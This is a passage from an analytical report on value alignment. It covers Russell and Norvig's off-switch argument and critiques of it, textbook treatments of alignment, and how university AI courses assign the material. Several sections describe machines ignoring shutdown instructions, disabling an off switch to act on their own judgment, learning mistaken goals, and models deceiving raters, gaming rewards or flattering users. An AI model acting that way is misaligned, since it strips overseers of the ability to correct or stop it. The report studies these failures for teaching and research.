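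Suppose a commuter takes the train instead of the bus on 73% of mornings, and that her choices follow the formula for π above, with *u* now the difference in value between train and bus. A difference of 1 with β at 1 gives 73%, and so does a difference of 10 with β at 10. A careful traveller who barely prefers the train therefore behaves the same as a careless one who strongly prefers it. More mornings of data won't distinguish them, because only the ratio of *u* to β affects her choices. The robot needs some other way to estimate how careless she is, and if that estimate is wrong, its estimate of her preferences will be wrong too.

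The navigation task showed a related effect. The learning method has a setting for how close to optimal the robot expects the human's behaviour to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate value. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour. When it expected perfection, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not show which was hers.

Evidence from real people suggests that simple models of rational choice are a poor starting point. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the block-building game Minecraft and tested several ways of predicting what human players would do. Two models that assumed players roughly followed the best strategy predicted their actions far worse than models trained to imitate recordings of them. The rational models also built about 80% of a house in three minutes, while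 people built 25%. An assistant that relied on such a model would mistake slowness or a wandering cursor for a preference. The imitation models needed recordings of only five people, but predicting where someone will place a block is much easier than predicting what she wants from a career.

### The scope of the proof

In chapter 1 of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig say the book shows that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective", but the book's hotel example proves a narrower claim.

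A designer can give even a machine with no uncertainty an incentive to accept the switch by rewarding it for being off. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tries such a reward on a machine that is unsure what the human wants. The machine lets itself be shut down, but it also shuts down when it is working properly, so it is useless. The reward would have the same effect on a machine that was certain of the human's objective, which refutes the "only if". The "if" is also false. A Robbie that puts *u* between 20 and 60 is uncertain about Harriet's preferences, but it gains nothing by asking because she wants the room at every value in that range. And a Robbie that is unsure whether she objects may still do better by acting without asking if she is careless or hates interruptions.

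A charitable reader can take the sentence to mean only the incentive that chapter 16 analyses, which comes from learning what Harriet wants. When asking her has no downside and her answer is reliable, uncertainty about whether she objects is both necessary and sufficient for that incentive. This is a fair defence for anyone who reads both chapters. But an instructor can easily assign chapter 1 alone, and without the words "in a simple setting", those students will learn a stronger claim than Russell and Norvig prove.

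The proof also assumes that Robbie maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth points out that free information may not be worth having if either assumption fails. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines will approximate it. If a machine gives any probability to updating wrongly, it should refuse to learn in at least one situation.

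Under some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case, an agent should avoid information because it might mislead. Russell had suggested making machines risk-averse as a safeguard, and Neth's argument shows that the kind of risk aversion matters. A machine that merely counts large losses more heavily in its utility function still benefits from a free and reliable answer.

### A machine that has learned enough

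Robbie has less reason to ask as it learns. If its belief about *u* is spread evenly from −*a* to 100 − *a*, the gain from asking is *a*²/200. This is 8 when *a* is 40, 0.5 when *a* is 10, and 0.005 when *a* is 1. In the last case, even a very small penalty for asking would make Robbie act without asking. If Robbie became completely certain of *u*, the gain would be zero, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot should defer only to a human who never errs.

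Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, a name that also appears in the references of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They worry that deference is temporary. People will most want an off switch for very capable machines, which may also be the ones that have finished learning.

The usual reply is that a machine that has learned what people want does no harm by acting on it. Even then, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe, a robot may lack some fact that the human has. For instance, Robbie might know exactly how Harriet feels about hotels but not that her client has just cancelled the meeting, in which case it should still ask.

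The reply works for a machine that is confident and right, but a machine that is confident and wrong behaves the same way, and people would need to switch that one off. Deference based on uncertainty protects them only if the machine's confidence matches its accuracy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn about Harriet's wishes only by letting her use the switch. If the robot had another source of information, such as her emails, it might disable the switch, read the emails, and then decide for itself.

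### A wrong prior

Everything Robbie learns depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with. If the prior restricts *u* to values between 0 and 100, negative values have zero probability and Robbie sees no reason to ask. If Harriet actually values the room at −30, Robbie can never learn this, because updating can't raise a probability from zero.

Carey shows how an ordinary programming error could have the same effect. His machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to people with one kind of preference and −50 to people with the other, and the machine correctly treats the two kinds as equally likely. But in one machine in ten, a sign error in the reward function makes the machine count the −50 as +54. Both 2 and 54 are better than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. It also ignores an instruction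 to shut down, because it scores shutting down at 0.

A faulty machine harms the person it meets 5% of the time. The average loss is 2.5 points, more than the most anyone could gain from the game, which is 2 points. The machine remains uncertain about human preferences, as Russell and Norvig recommend, but it is certain of the formula that turns preferences into rewards.

Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the switch. The human can now order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which yields 1 point in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other. But if the faulty machine can avoid the switch, it does, and the benefit disappears. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small component that engineers can check, instead of on an entire prior and reward function being right.

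A supporter of the framework could answer that Carey's machine wasn't uncertain enough, since it never considered that its reward function might have the wrong sign. Carey anticipates this objection and replies that, to cover every such error, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the more moderate point that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. On that view, assistance games could still be one safeguard among several, but Carey seems right that they can't replace a working off switch.

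A robot's prior can lead it to the wrong goal even when it gives the true goal some probability. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building a Tetris shape from blocks. The person's shape needs the next block at the side, but the robot suspects that she wants another shape, for which the side and the top would do equally well. If she places a block at the side, the robot reasons that she would certainly do this if she wanted the first shape, and would do it half the time if she wanted the other. A robot that began with a 30% belief in her shape now has 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%, so it builds the wrong one. Placing the block on top would make the robot more confident in the wrong shape. If the robot starts with a belief of more than two-thirds in the wrong shape, none of her moves will correct it in time.

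Lazarski and Fisac trace the failure to the robot's assumption that the human acts as if she were alone. If the robot expects her to choose moves that inform it, a block at the side becomes a clear signal, because someone who wanted the other shape would have put it on top. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works in one round for a particular class of games. The paperclips and staples example has the same lesson. The result suggests that a better model of the human can make up for a fairly bad prior, though it can't help if the robot assigns the right answer zero probability.

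### Inner alignment

The argument so far assumes that Robbie is trying to satisfy Harriet's preferences. A programmer who writes a planning algorithm by hand can put that goal into the code, but developers who train a neural network can't simply look inside it to see what goal it has learned.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls the resulting difficulty the *inner alignment* problem. Training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, and this goal might differ from the one the developers used in training. Suppose every room Harriet disliked during training was expensive. A network that learned to avoid high prices would score just as well as one that learned to please her. Later, it might book a cheap room beside a building site without asking her. This could happen even if the developers had specified the assistance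 game perfectly.

The 2019 paper described its own case as "still only speculative" and said the problem might not arise if trained networks do not pursue goals of their own. But that would not make the deference result apply to them, because the proof is about machines that weigh probabilities and choose the best expected outcome. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

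Defenders can fairly say that Russell and Norvig were answering an earlier question, what objective a machine should have, which developers would need to answer even if training always worked as intended. But this is still the most serious objection for a student who will go on to train networks, because it applies even when the prior is right, Harriet answers correctly and asking her has no drawbacks.

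### Language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, is related to inverse reinforcement learning. Both infer a reward from human choices, and developers usually fit the reward model with the same logistic formula that describes Harriet's slips. But developers then treat the reward model as if it were the true objective, which is a return to what Russell and Norvig call the standard model.

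Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell, object that this training can reward a model for deceiving raters. They add that when raters judge single replies, a model has little reason to ask what the user meant. Scoring whole conversations would avoid part of the second problem but not the first. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on whether the user gets what she wants, so a clarifying question increases that reward if it leads to a better result.

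Until recently, researchers could solve such games only when there were about ten possible goals. The Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, one for each structure the player might have in mind. The assistant can't see the plan, and it gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each incorrect block. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict both the player's goal and her next actions, and used these predictions to plan ahead.

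They compared this assistant with one trained to imitate a human expert, much as developers train a language model before applying human feedback. With a simulated player, the imitator built about 3% of the house and saved hardly any work. The assistance-game version built 26% and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistance-game version often removed the others like them.

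This shows that an assistance game can work with real people and at a much larger scale than the office-supplies example. It doesn't show that the approach beats reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out of the comparison as too hard to apply in Minecraft. It also doesn't test whether the assistant would let people switch it off. Their assistant is a trained network, so the inner alignment problem applies to it too.

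For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues offer only a plan. The assistant would talk to a second model playing a user with a hidden task, and a third model that knew the task would judge whether the conversation had completed it. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. They expect less deception because fooling the simulated user would bring no reward. An assistant that learned to fool the judge would still be rewarded.

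## Value alignment in other AI textbooks

Students who take machine learning instead of the introductory AI course usually learn from other books. Some of these books contain very little about what objective a machine should have. Others use "alignment" often, but to mean a stage in training a chatbot. A student could therefore pass an exam on alignment without meeting the argument in Russell and Norvig's first chapter.

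### General textbooks

*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, is one of the best-known textbooks on neural networks. Its twenty chapters run from linear algebra to generative models, and none is about ethics, safety or the choice of objectives. A newer book with the same main title, by Bishop and Bishop (2023), also has twenty chapters and none on these subjects. Readers of both books learn to choose a loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors, on statistical grounds. For example, they learn to use squared error for predicting house prices. They also learn in detail how to minimise the loss. Russell and Norvig would call this approach the standard model, and a reader of either book has little reason to suspect that there is an alternative.

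The question is harder to avoid in reinforcement learning, where the designer has to choose a reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) raise it in the third chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, the usual introduction to the subject. They advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that earns points for taking pieces might take them and lose the game. They return to the problem at more length in the last chapter, warning that an agent may find unexpected and even dangerous ways to get its reward. They compare this to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it causes a flood.

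Sutton and Barto advise designers to choose rewards carefully and to borrow safety methods from control engineering. Russell and Norvig go further and want the machine itself to be uncertain about its objective. In *Reward Engineering*, Hahsler builds a whole lecture at Southern Methodist University around the section on designing rewards in Sutton and Barto's last chapter, which instructors can easily run out of time to cover.

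The third edition (2023) of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's general AI textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, has a section on social impact in every chapter and a separate chapter on the subject. The first chapter lists harms to racialised groups, elections and vaccination campaigns. Poole and Mackworth's lecture slides for the separate chapter, *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), include "Values and Bias" as a topic and quote a call for people to tell carmakers their preferences before anyone allows cars to make ethical decisions. Much of this is AI ethics, although the quotation about cars also concerns whose objectives a machine should have. An instructor teaching any chapter can also assign its short section on social impact.

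Simon Prince discusses value alignment by name in *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023). The topic opens the last chapter, which he wrote with the philosopher Travis LaCroix and which also appeared separately as *Deep Learning and Ethics* (2023). The rest of the chapter covers subjects such as bias, privacy, military use and environmental damage. Prince and LaCroix say they want to start conversations rather than advise readers on how to be more ethical. They include two problems on value alignment for students to discuss.

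Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the newest treatment in *Speech and Language Processing*, an undergraduate textbook on language models that they revise online. They added an opening chapter in their release of 19 August 2026, so no course before that autumn could have assigned it. In "Safety and Alignment", a section of about two pages near the end of the chapter, they define alignment as getting language models to avoid harm by acting in line with human needs and values. They call this "a very underspecified concept" and ask whose needs and values it refers to, and what happens when values conflict.

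Most of the section is a list of harms, from lonely users who become dependent on chatbots to speech recognition that works badly for older people. Jurafsky and Martin give one sentence to existential risk, the possibility that advanced models might pursue goals of their own and cause mass harm. An exercise at the end of the chapter covers sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Students ask a model a question, tell it confidently that its answer was wrong, and see whether it changes its answer. They then design a way to measure how often this happens. The exercise is good because a student can do it in an afternoon and see the failure directly. It would be better if students also considered whether training on human preferences could have taught the model to agree, since raters who enjoy agreement will tend to choose agreeable answers.

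### Books written to teach alignment

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, covers the widest range of topics in his *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). He begins with catastrophic risks, including malicious use, AI systems that escape control, and races between developers, and then explains how neural networks work. Alignment is one section in a chapter on the safety of single systems, alongside monitoring and robustness. The book's website has an accompanying course and curriculum.

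His next chapter applies ideas from safety engineering. One is to count the "nines" in a system's reliability, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. For a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, the third nine cuts the failures from 100 to 10. Counting nines works well for failures that engineers can recognise and count. It would be less useful for a system with the wrong objective, which might make all 10,000 decisions exactly as its designers specified and still do harm.

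*Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2025) is a 354-page book that its publisher recommends for undergraduates in both the humanities and the sciences. LaCroix begins with the usual definition of value alignment, that AI systems should share humanity's values, and then replaces it with one based on the principal-agent framework from economics. In this framework, a principal delegates a task to an agent, and the arrangement can go wrong if the agent has different aims or knows things that the principal doesn't. LaCroix therefore examines value alignment under the headings of objectives, information and principals.

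A bank's program for scoring loan applications illustrates all of these. It may use an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for whether she will repay, which is a badly chosen objective. Perhaps nobody can tell her why it rejected her, which is a problem of information. It acts for the bank, but she bears the consequences, which raises the question of whose goals it should serve. Biased lending therefore counts as misalignment on LaCroix's definition, even if the program isn't very capable.

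This definition brings much of AI ethics under value alignment. It also changes which dangers seem central. LaCroix puts superintelligence and the control problem in an appendix, whereas Hendrycks starts with catastrophe. An instructor's choice between the two books will largely determine what students think the subject is. LaCroix's approach has the advantage that students can study cases that have already happened. But the framework was built for agents that people hire and can usually dismiss for disobeying, whereas the hardest question in Russell and Norvig's account is what to do about a machine that people can't dismiss.

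The AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, follows current technical research more closely. It has separate chapters on specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly written objective, and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from training that seemed to go well.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes for people with some quantitative background who want to understand how developers train language models after the first stage. He traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control, then covers data collection and the main algorithms. In its description of the book, the publisher calls these algorithms "the heart of alignment" and says the book leaves out "irrelevant academic details", but lists reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting faults in its reward,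 among the failures readers will explore. The slides on the book's website, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describe how the method improved ChatGPT's format and style and made it a product that people could use every day.

### Two meanings of alignment

LaCroix and Lambert use "alignment" to mean different things. For LaCroix, it is the open problem of deciding which objectives machines should have and working out how people can give them those objectives. In Lambert's field, it is something developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text, so that it follows instructions and gives answers people like. Developers have aligned thousands of models in Lambert's sense, including some bad ones, but nobody yet knows how to align a very capable machine in LaCroix's sense.

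Lecturers use the second sense too. *Instruction tuning & alignment* (Vu, 2026) presents an "AI alignment pipeline" of pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bunescu's slides for a language processing course at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, *Post-Training for Alignment with User Intent*, label the final product the "Aligned Model".

| Book or chapter | Meaning of "alignment" | Place | Technical content | Student work |
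|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning and Ethics* | Open problem | Start of Prince's last chapter | Concepts, without a training method | Two discussion problems |
| LaCroix | Open problem | Whole book | Machine learning basics and ways to measure alignment | Case studies |
| Jurafsky and Martin | Both | First chapter, with training methods later | Training methods | An exercise on sycophancy in the first chapter |
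| Lambert | Stage of training | Whole book | Algorithms and data collection | Hands-on experiments |

#### A passage on the open problem

In *Deep Learning and Ethics*, Prince and LaCroix divide the technical part of value alignment in two. One part, *outer alignment*, concerns the gap between the loss function and what people want. Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and so may draw many games instead of winning them. Sutton and Barto used almost the same example to give practical advice, but here it introduces a general problem.

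*Inner alignment* concerns a machine that goes wrong even though its loss function is right, for instance because its training data didn't represent the situations in which it was later used. Researchers introduced the term in 2019 for a narrower problem, that of learned goals. Prince and LaCroix also separate the technical question of how to put values into a machine from the normative question of which values to put in.

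A student can use these distinctions to work out what has gone wrong with a chatbot that flatters people. If the raters rewarded flattery, the loss function was at fault. If the raters penalised it but the model still flatters users on subjects that never came up in training, the fault lies in what the model learned. And if some users want flattery and others don't, better training won't settle what the chatbot should do.

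The two problems at the end of the chapter make students apply this. The first asks what is missing from the usual statement that AI should share humanity's values. The second asks students to restate Goodhart's law for value alignment. The law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A student who can answer both problems has understood a good deal of Russell and Norvig's argument. But this part of the chapter contains no method for training a model to behave better, such as a way to reduce the chatbot's flattery.

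#### A passage on the stage of training

In their August 2025 draft, Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained only to predict words is neither very helpful nor very safe. Early models asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might respond with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Jurafsky and Martin use *model alignment* to mean the further training that corrects this. Developers train the model first on instructions with good responses, then on comparisons between responses.

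For the second step, a reward model gives each answer *o* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *o*). If a rater preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, the loss for that comparison is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,o_w)-r(x,o_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function that described Harriet's slips. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1 and the other scores 0. The predicted probability that a rater would prefer *w* is then 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training raises the difference to 3, the probability becomes 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. If the scores are the wrong way round, at 0 and 1, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes them apart in the other direction.

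The loss does not depend on whether the preferred answer is true. In the 2026 draft, Jurafsky and Martin reprint a comparison from a real dataset that asks whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes," and the chosen answer falsely claims that in America all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies. Jurafsky and Martin note this, and say that the method seems to help as long as the chosen answer is better than the other one. They also say that developers can use preference training to improve any aspect of a model, including its dessert recipes. The second sense of alignment is therefore only loosely tied to human values.

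Developers then train the language model, π, to produce answers that score well:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,o)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, for moving too far from the starting model, π_ref. If the new model is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is β ln 10, or 0.23 when β is 0.1. Jurafsky and Martin explain that without the penalty the model would typically lose what it had learned in pretraining.

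The penalty also limits the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the language model close to its starting point. A language model trained hard enough to score well will exploit those errors. Jurafsky and Martin give students most of what they need to work this out, since they call the learned reward a "noisy surrogate" for the true one. But in the 2025 draft, the heading "Limitations of Preference-Based Learning" has no text under it. In the 2026 opening chapter they explain Goodhart's law, but as a problem with automatic scores for translation and speech recognition.

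The draft covers direct preference optimisation in more detail. This method trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so developers keep two models in memory instead of four. This saves computing, but it also removes the separate reward model, so students no longer have an explicit objective to examine and criticise.

Jurafsky and Martin also report research showing that language models avoid asking users for clarification, and so act on wrong assumptions about what users want. Anyone who had worked through the deference result would recognise this as the robot's mistake in booking the hotel without asking Harriet. The finding is also about how people establish shared understanding in conversation, and Jurafsky and Martin discuss it that way, so an instructor would have to point out the connection to deference.

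Still, a student who learns only the second sense knows how developers turned raw text predictors into the assistants people use, which is important and which Russell and Norvig's 2020 readers don't learn. Neither passage can replace the other, because the first teaches students to criticise an objective but not to train a model on one, and the second does roughly the reverse.

### Books as evidence about teaching

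Textbooks are good evidence of what students could have read by a certain date and the vocabulary they probably picked up. Bunescu lists Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on post-training as supplementary material, and his slides use "alignment" in the same sense as the chapter. The book may not be the cause, because developers of language models also use the word this way and lecturers read their papers.

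As with Russell and Norvig, a course's choice of textbook is weak evidence of what it covered. An instructor who uses Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville for the mathematics can still assign other readings for a week on value alignment, and a class that uses Prince's book can stop at chapter 20, before the book discusses value alignment.

The two meanings of "alignment" also make courses hard to count. A search of syllabi for the word would find Vu's lecture on training methods as readily as a seminar on LaCroix. It could also miss Hahsler's lecture on reward engineering, even though students there may well confront the difficulty of writing down what they want. The tasks an instructor sets are better evidence than the word. Students who have to explain why an objective is incomplete are studying the open problem, while those who only have to implement the loss function above are studying a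 stage of training.

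## What introductory AI courses do with the textbook

In 2020, a reader of the new fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook wrote on an online forum, partly joking, that everyone who got a computer science degree from then on would know value alignment was a problem. Almost 1,500 colleges and universities used the book, and its first chapter now included the example of a chess machine that cheats, with a triangle in the margin to mark an important point. If the reader's reasoning were sound, revising one chapter would be enough to teach value alignment to a generation of programmers.

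### What the adoption figure counts

The figure matches a list that Russell and Norvig keep on the book's website. In the preface to the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, they described it as a list of "over 1000 schools that have used the book". In the preface to the fourth edition, published in 2020, they kept the wording but raised the number to 1,400. Because they printed that number in the fourth edition itself, the schools it counts must have used earlier editions, whose first chapters don't contain the argument about objectives.

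The list counts schools, and a university presumably qualifies if one instructor assigns the book to one class, whether that class has 20 students or 800. The list also includes any school that "has used" the book, so a university could stay on it years after its instructor moved to another book. The forum writer's conclusion also assumes that all these schools switched to the new edition and assigned its first chapter to every computer science student.

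### A chapter a week

Russell and Norvig's advice to instructors has hardly changed since 2003. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* has 28 chapters, up from 27, and they still allow about a week for each and let instructors with only one semester choose among them. They don't name any chapter that every course should include, so an instructor can leave out everything on value alignment and still follow their advice.

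At one chapter a week, a fifteen-week semester without exams or holidays would cover 15 of the 28 chapters, and a ten-week quarter would cover 10. A class that worked through the US edition in order would end the semester with probabilistic programming, in chapter 15, and miss the deference result at the end of chapter 16. On the quarter system, the class would end with knowledge representation, in chapter 10. It would need 27 weeks to reach the chapter on ethics and safety.

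The ethics chapter needs so little of the earlier mathematics that instructors could teach it in any week. But because it is the second-to-last chapter, instructors who fall behind in October and have to drop something by December may still cut it. Cutting it disrupts almost nothing, whereas students who missed Bayesian networks would be unable to follow several other lectures.

Courses are much more likely to keep Chapter 1. Instructors need something to assign for the first class, when students aren't ready for technical reading and nobody has fallen behind yet. The argument about objectives also comes early in the chapter, before page 5 of the US edition. The foundations and history of AI take up most of the next 25 pages, and the section on risks starts on page 31, so a student who stops reading during the history will have read about the self-driving car but not the gorilla problem.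 However, instructors may never return to the chapter after the first week, because it contains no algorithm to implement and little to calculate in an exam.

### A course that listed the book and didn't use it

Pisan listed the book for his Bothell course in 2023 and 2026 but taught from his own materials. He compares the two syllabuses in a table and warns that the row for textbooks "records what was assigned on paper, nothing more". His projects on search and reinforcement learning drew on a series that Berkeley, Russell's university, built around the game Pac-Man, so Berkeley's programming assignments shaped the course more than Russell's book did.

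Berkeley's own introductory AI course, CS 188, didn't require the book either, at least in spring 2017. Its edX page recommended Russell and Norvig to students who wanted to read more but described the book as "not a course textbook".

Pisan's 2023 syllabus listed ethics as one of the learning outcomes connected with ABET, the American body that accredits computing degrees. He describes the place of ethics as "in practice nominal". Exams made up 40% of the grade, projects 45% and exercises 15%, and he didn't grade any written reflection.

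By 2026 Pisan had removed the exams and added the *Universal Paperclips* assignment. Students recorded their progress in a shared spreadsheet as they played, and the essay afterwards had five prompts, including the one on value alignment. Another covered *instrumental convergence*, the idea that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as getting money and computing power. A third covered the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal. Pisan also asked about machines that behave well until they are strong enough to stop behaving well, and whether a machine that perfectly fulfils its utility function can be evil or whether its designers are to blame.

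That is a lot of the alignment argument to cover in the first week of an ordinary course. The game probably helps, because students produce the machine's behaviour themselves. After trading away everything else for more paperclips, they have less reason to think that only a stupid or malicious machine would do it.

The essays are weaker evidence that students thought about the idea. Pisan required students to write reflections in their own voice, but a chatbot can produce a plausible one in seconds, which is why he redesigned the course.

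He also ran three ethics exercises in class, in weeks two to four, on professors who use AI to teach, students who use it for their work, and fair ways to grade a course where everyone has it. None is about what objective a machine should have, so anyone counting sessions labelled "ethics" would include these three and could miss the paperclip assignment. Attendance fell from 44 of the 46 students in week two to 39 in week three and 36 in week four, so a fifth of the class can be absent even from an early session.

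### The editions and pages that courses assign

Public pages for two other American courses list chapter 1 for the first class, as the forum writer would have hoped, but both courses used the third edition. Arizona State University's *CSE 471* (2026) assigned the chapter for 13 January. For ECS 170, UC Davis's introductory course, the *Tentative Course Schedule* (2025) lists it for the opening class and again a week later for a lecture on traditions in AI, and the *course info* page gives the third edition as the textbook.

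Students who did this reading therefore got the old first chapter, without the argument against fixed objectives. Neither instructor explains the choice of edition, but used copies of an older edition are usually cheaper, and an instructor's slides and homework may follow its numbering. Both editions cover intelligent agents in chapter 2 and search in chapter 3. Russell and Norvig estimate that only about a quarter of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* is brand new, so the older edition works nearly as well for a class on search.

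Some courses that did move to the fourth edition start their reading after chapter 1. The University of Rochester's *442 Fall 2026* (2026) requires the book, but the first reading, for 1 September, is section 3.0, on problem solving. The class then covers chapters 3 to 8 in about six weeks, very close to the pace Russell and Norvig suggest. The University of Washington's *CSE 473* (2026) lists slides but no reading for the introductory lecture, then assigns chapter 2. The university's *Schedule and Meeting Policies* for the same course in winter 2025 lists the fourth edition as "recommended, but not required".

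The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *CS540 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins with language models, in section 23.1 of the textbook, and continues through clustering, regression and neural networks, so its opening weeks resemble a machine learning course. An instructor who uses the textbook this way, as a reference work, has no particular reason to assign a chapter about what AI is for.

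Other instructors don't assign a textbook. Stanford's *CS221* (2025) has none, and tells students they can learn everything from the lecture notes and homework. UC San Diego's CSE 25 doesn't closely follow any book, but suggests Poole and Mackworth as an optional reference. Georgia Tech's *CS3600 Syllabus* (2026) names Russell and Norvig but gives neither an edition nor a reading schedule.

| Course | Term | Textbook | First reading listed from Russell and Norvig |
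|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona State University, CSE 471 | Spring 2026 | Third edition | Chapter 1 |
| UC Davis, ECS 170 | Autumn 2025 | Third edition | Chapter 1 |
| University of Rochester, 442 | Autumn 2026 | Fourth edition, required | Section 3.0 |
| University of Washington, CSE 473 | Summer 2026 | Fourth edition, recommended in winter 2025 | Chapter 2 |
| University of Wisconsin-Madison, CS540 | Spring 2026 | Fourth edition, judging by the section numbers | Sections 23.1 and 20.2 |
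| Georgia Tech, CS3600 | Summer 2026 | Edition not given | No reading schedule |
| Stanford, CS221 | Autumn 2025 | None required | None |

Both courses in the table that assign chapter 1 use the edition without the argument, and the courses that use the fourth edition start elsewhere in the book. Seven courses are too few to show how common this is, and they aren't a random sample, since all are American and have instructors who put enough material online for outsiders to read. They do show that not every student whose university uses the book is assigned the fourth edition's first chapter.

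### Sessions on ethics and society

Instructors can teach value alignment without the textbook, and what they cover can change a lot from one year to the next, as it has at Stanford. In 2023, Stanford's CS221 included an optional module on "AI Misalignment", grouped with extra material on learning algorithms and games. It covered reward hacking and negative side effects, which are harms to things the objective leaves out, such as a vase that a cleaning robot knocks over on its way to the dirt.

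In autumn 2025 Percy Liang gave a lecture called "AI & Society", which Stanford marked as new. It was the eighteenth of twenty lectures. The last of the eight homework assignments was also on society, so the subject counted towards the grade. The lecture and homework titles don't show whether students discussed what objectives machines should have, and a lecture on AI and society could easily cover jobs, copyright and bias instead.

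Moses Charikar and Zachary Robertson taught Stanford's *CS221* in spring 2026. Their schedule omits the society lecture and homework, as well as the new lectures on language models and AI supply chains. The term ended with a single session for the conclusion, a summary and the future of AI. Lack of time doesn't explain this very well, because the spring course had more lecture time than the autumn one. It had eighteen 110-minute slots, or 33 hours, compared with twenty 80-minute slots, or just under 27 hours. Different instructors chose different topics. Someone surveying AI courses could therefore record Stanford as having an assessed session on society or none, depending on the term.

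Georgia Tech lists ethics as a course goal but doesn't schedule a date for it. By the end of the summer 2026 course, students should be able to "critically assess ethical implications and biases in AI systems" and propose ways to reduce the biases. Georgia Tech doesn't mention alignment or safety in the syllabus. Half the grade comes from four programming projects on search, reinforcement learning, probability and neural networks, most of them set in the text adventure game *Zork*, and none of the project descriptions includes ethics. The instructor could assess the ethics goal through the exams, the class activities or the short reflections after each project, which are worth 10% of the grade in total and ask students to consider how people use the algorithm in the real world. A student could discuss ethics in these reflections, for example by examining the reward function in the second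 project, but could also write all four about efficiency.

Other courses tend to cover the subject briefly and late. The University of Washington's *Course Description* (2026) for CSE 415, a second introductory course, has the class "touch briefly on ethical issues and the future of AI" after the technical topics. The last class in the University of Rochester's *CSC 242 Artificial Intelligence (Spring 2026)* (2026) was "The Future of AI", with the reading still to be decided, so it is unclear whether it covered value alignment. At least one instructor using the fourth edition has scheduled "AI Alignment", but also near the end, shortly before the project presentations.

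A course can also start with ethics. In spring 2022, UT Austin combined AI ethics with the introduction in the first week, then covered search, constraint satisfaction, games and reinforcement learning. George Mason University (2026) follows almost the same order but has only an introduction in week one, so including ethics needn't displace any of the usual topics. But students in week one haven't learned what an expected value is, so they can discuss why objectives matter but can't follow the proof that an uncertain robot should ask.

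### Places for the idea in the technical lectures

The best place for that proof may be the middle of the course. UT Austin and George Mason teach decision networks, diagrams for finding the action with the highest expected utility. In the US version of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, section 16.5 covers decision networks, section 16.6 the value of information, and section 16.7 Robbie and Harriet. A class that has covered sections 16.5 and 16.6 could follow the hotel example in section 16.7 in perhaps twenty minutes. The example would be a good exercise on the value of information even if the instructor has no interest in AI safety.

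Instructors could also raise value alignment when they teach reinforcement learning. One of Stanford's assignments uses Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can reach a flag at the top. If an instructor changed the reward so that the car earned a point for every moment it spent high on either slope, and the run still ended at the flag, a well-trained car might avoid the flag to keep earning points. Students would see a badly written objective fail in code they had just written, and the instructor would need only a few extra minutes.

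The descriptions of these courses don't require an instructor to make that connection. Carnegie Mellon University's *15281 Artificial Intelligence*, for example, is about making "satisficing or optimal" decisions to achieve goals, where "satisficing" means good enough. That wording fits the standard model, in which somebody has already chosen the goals.

### Earlier studies of syllabuses

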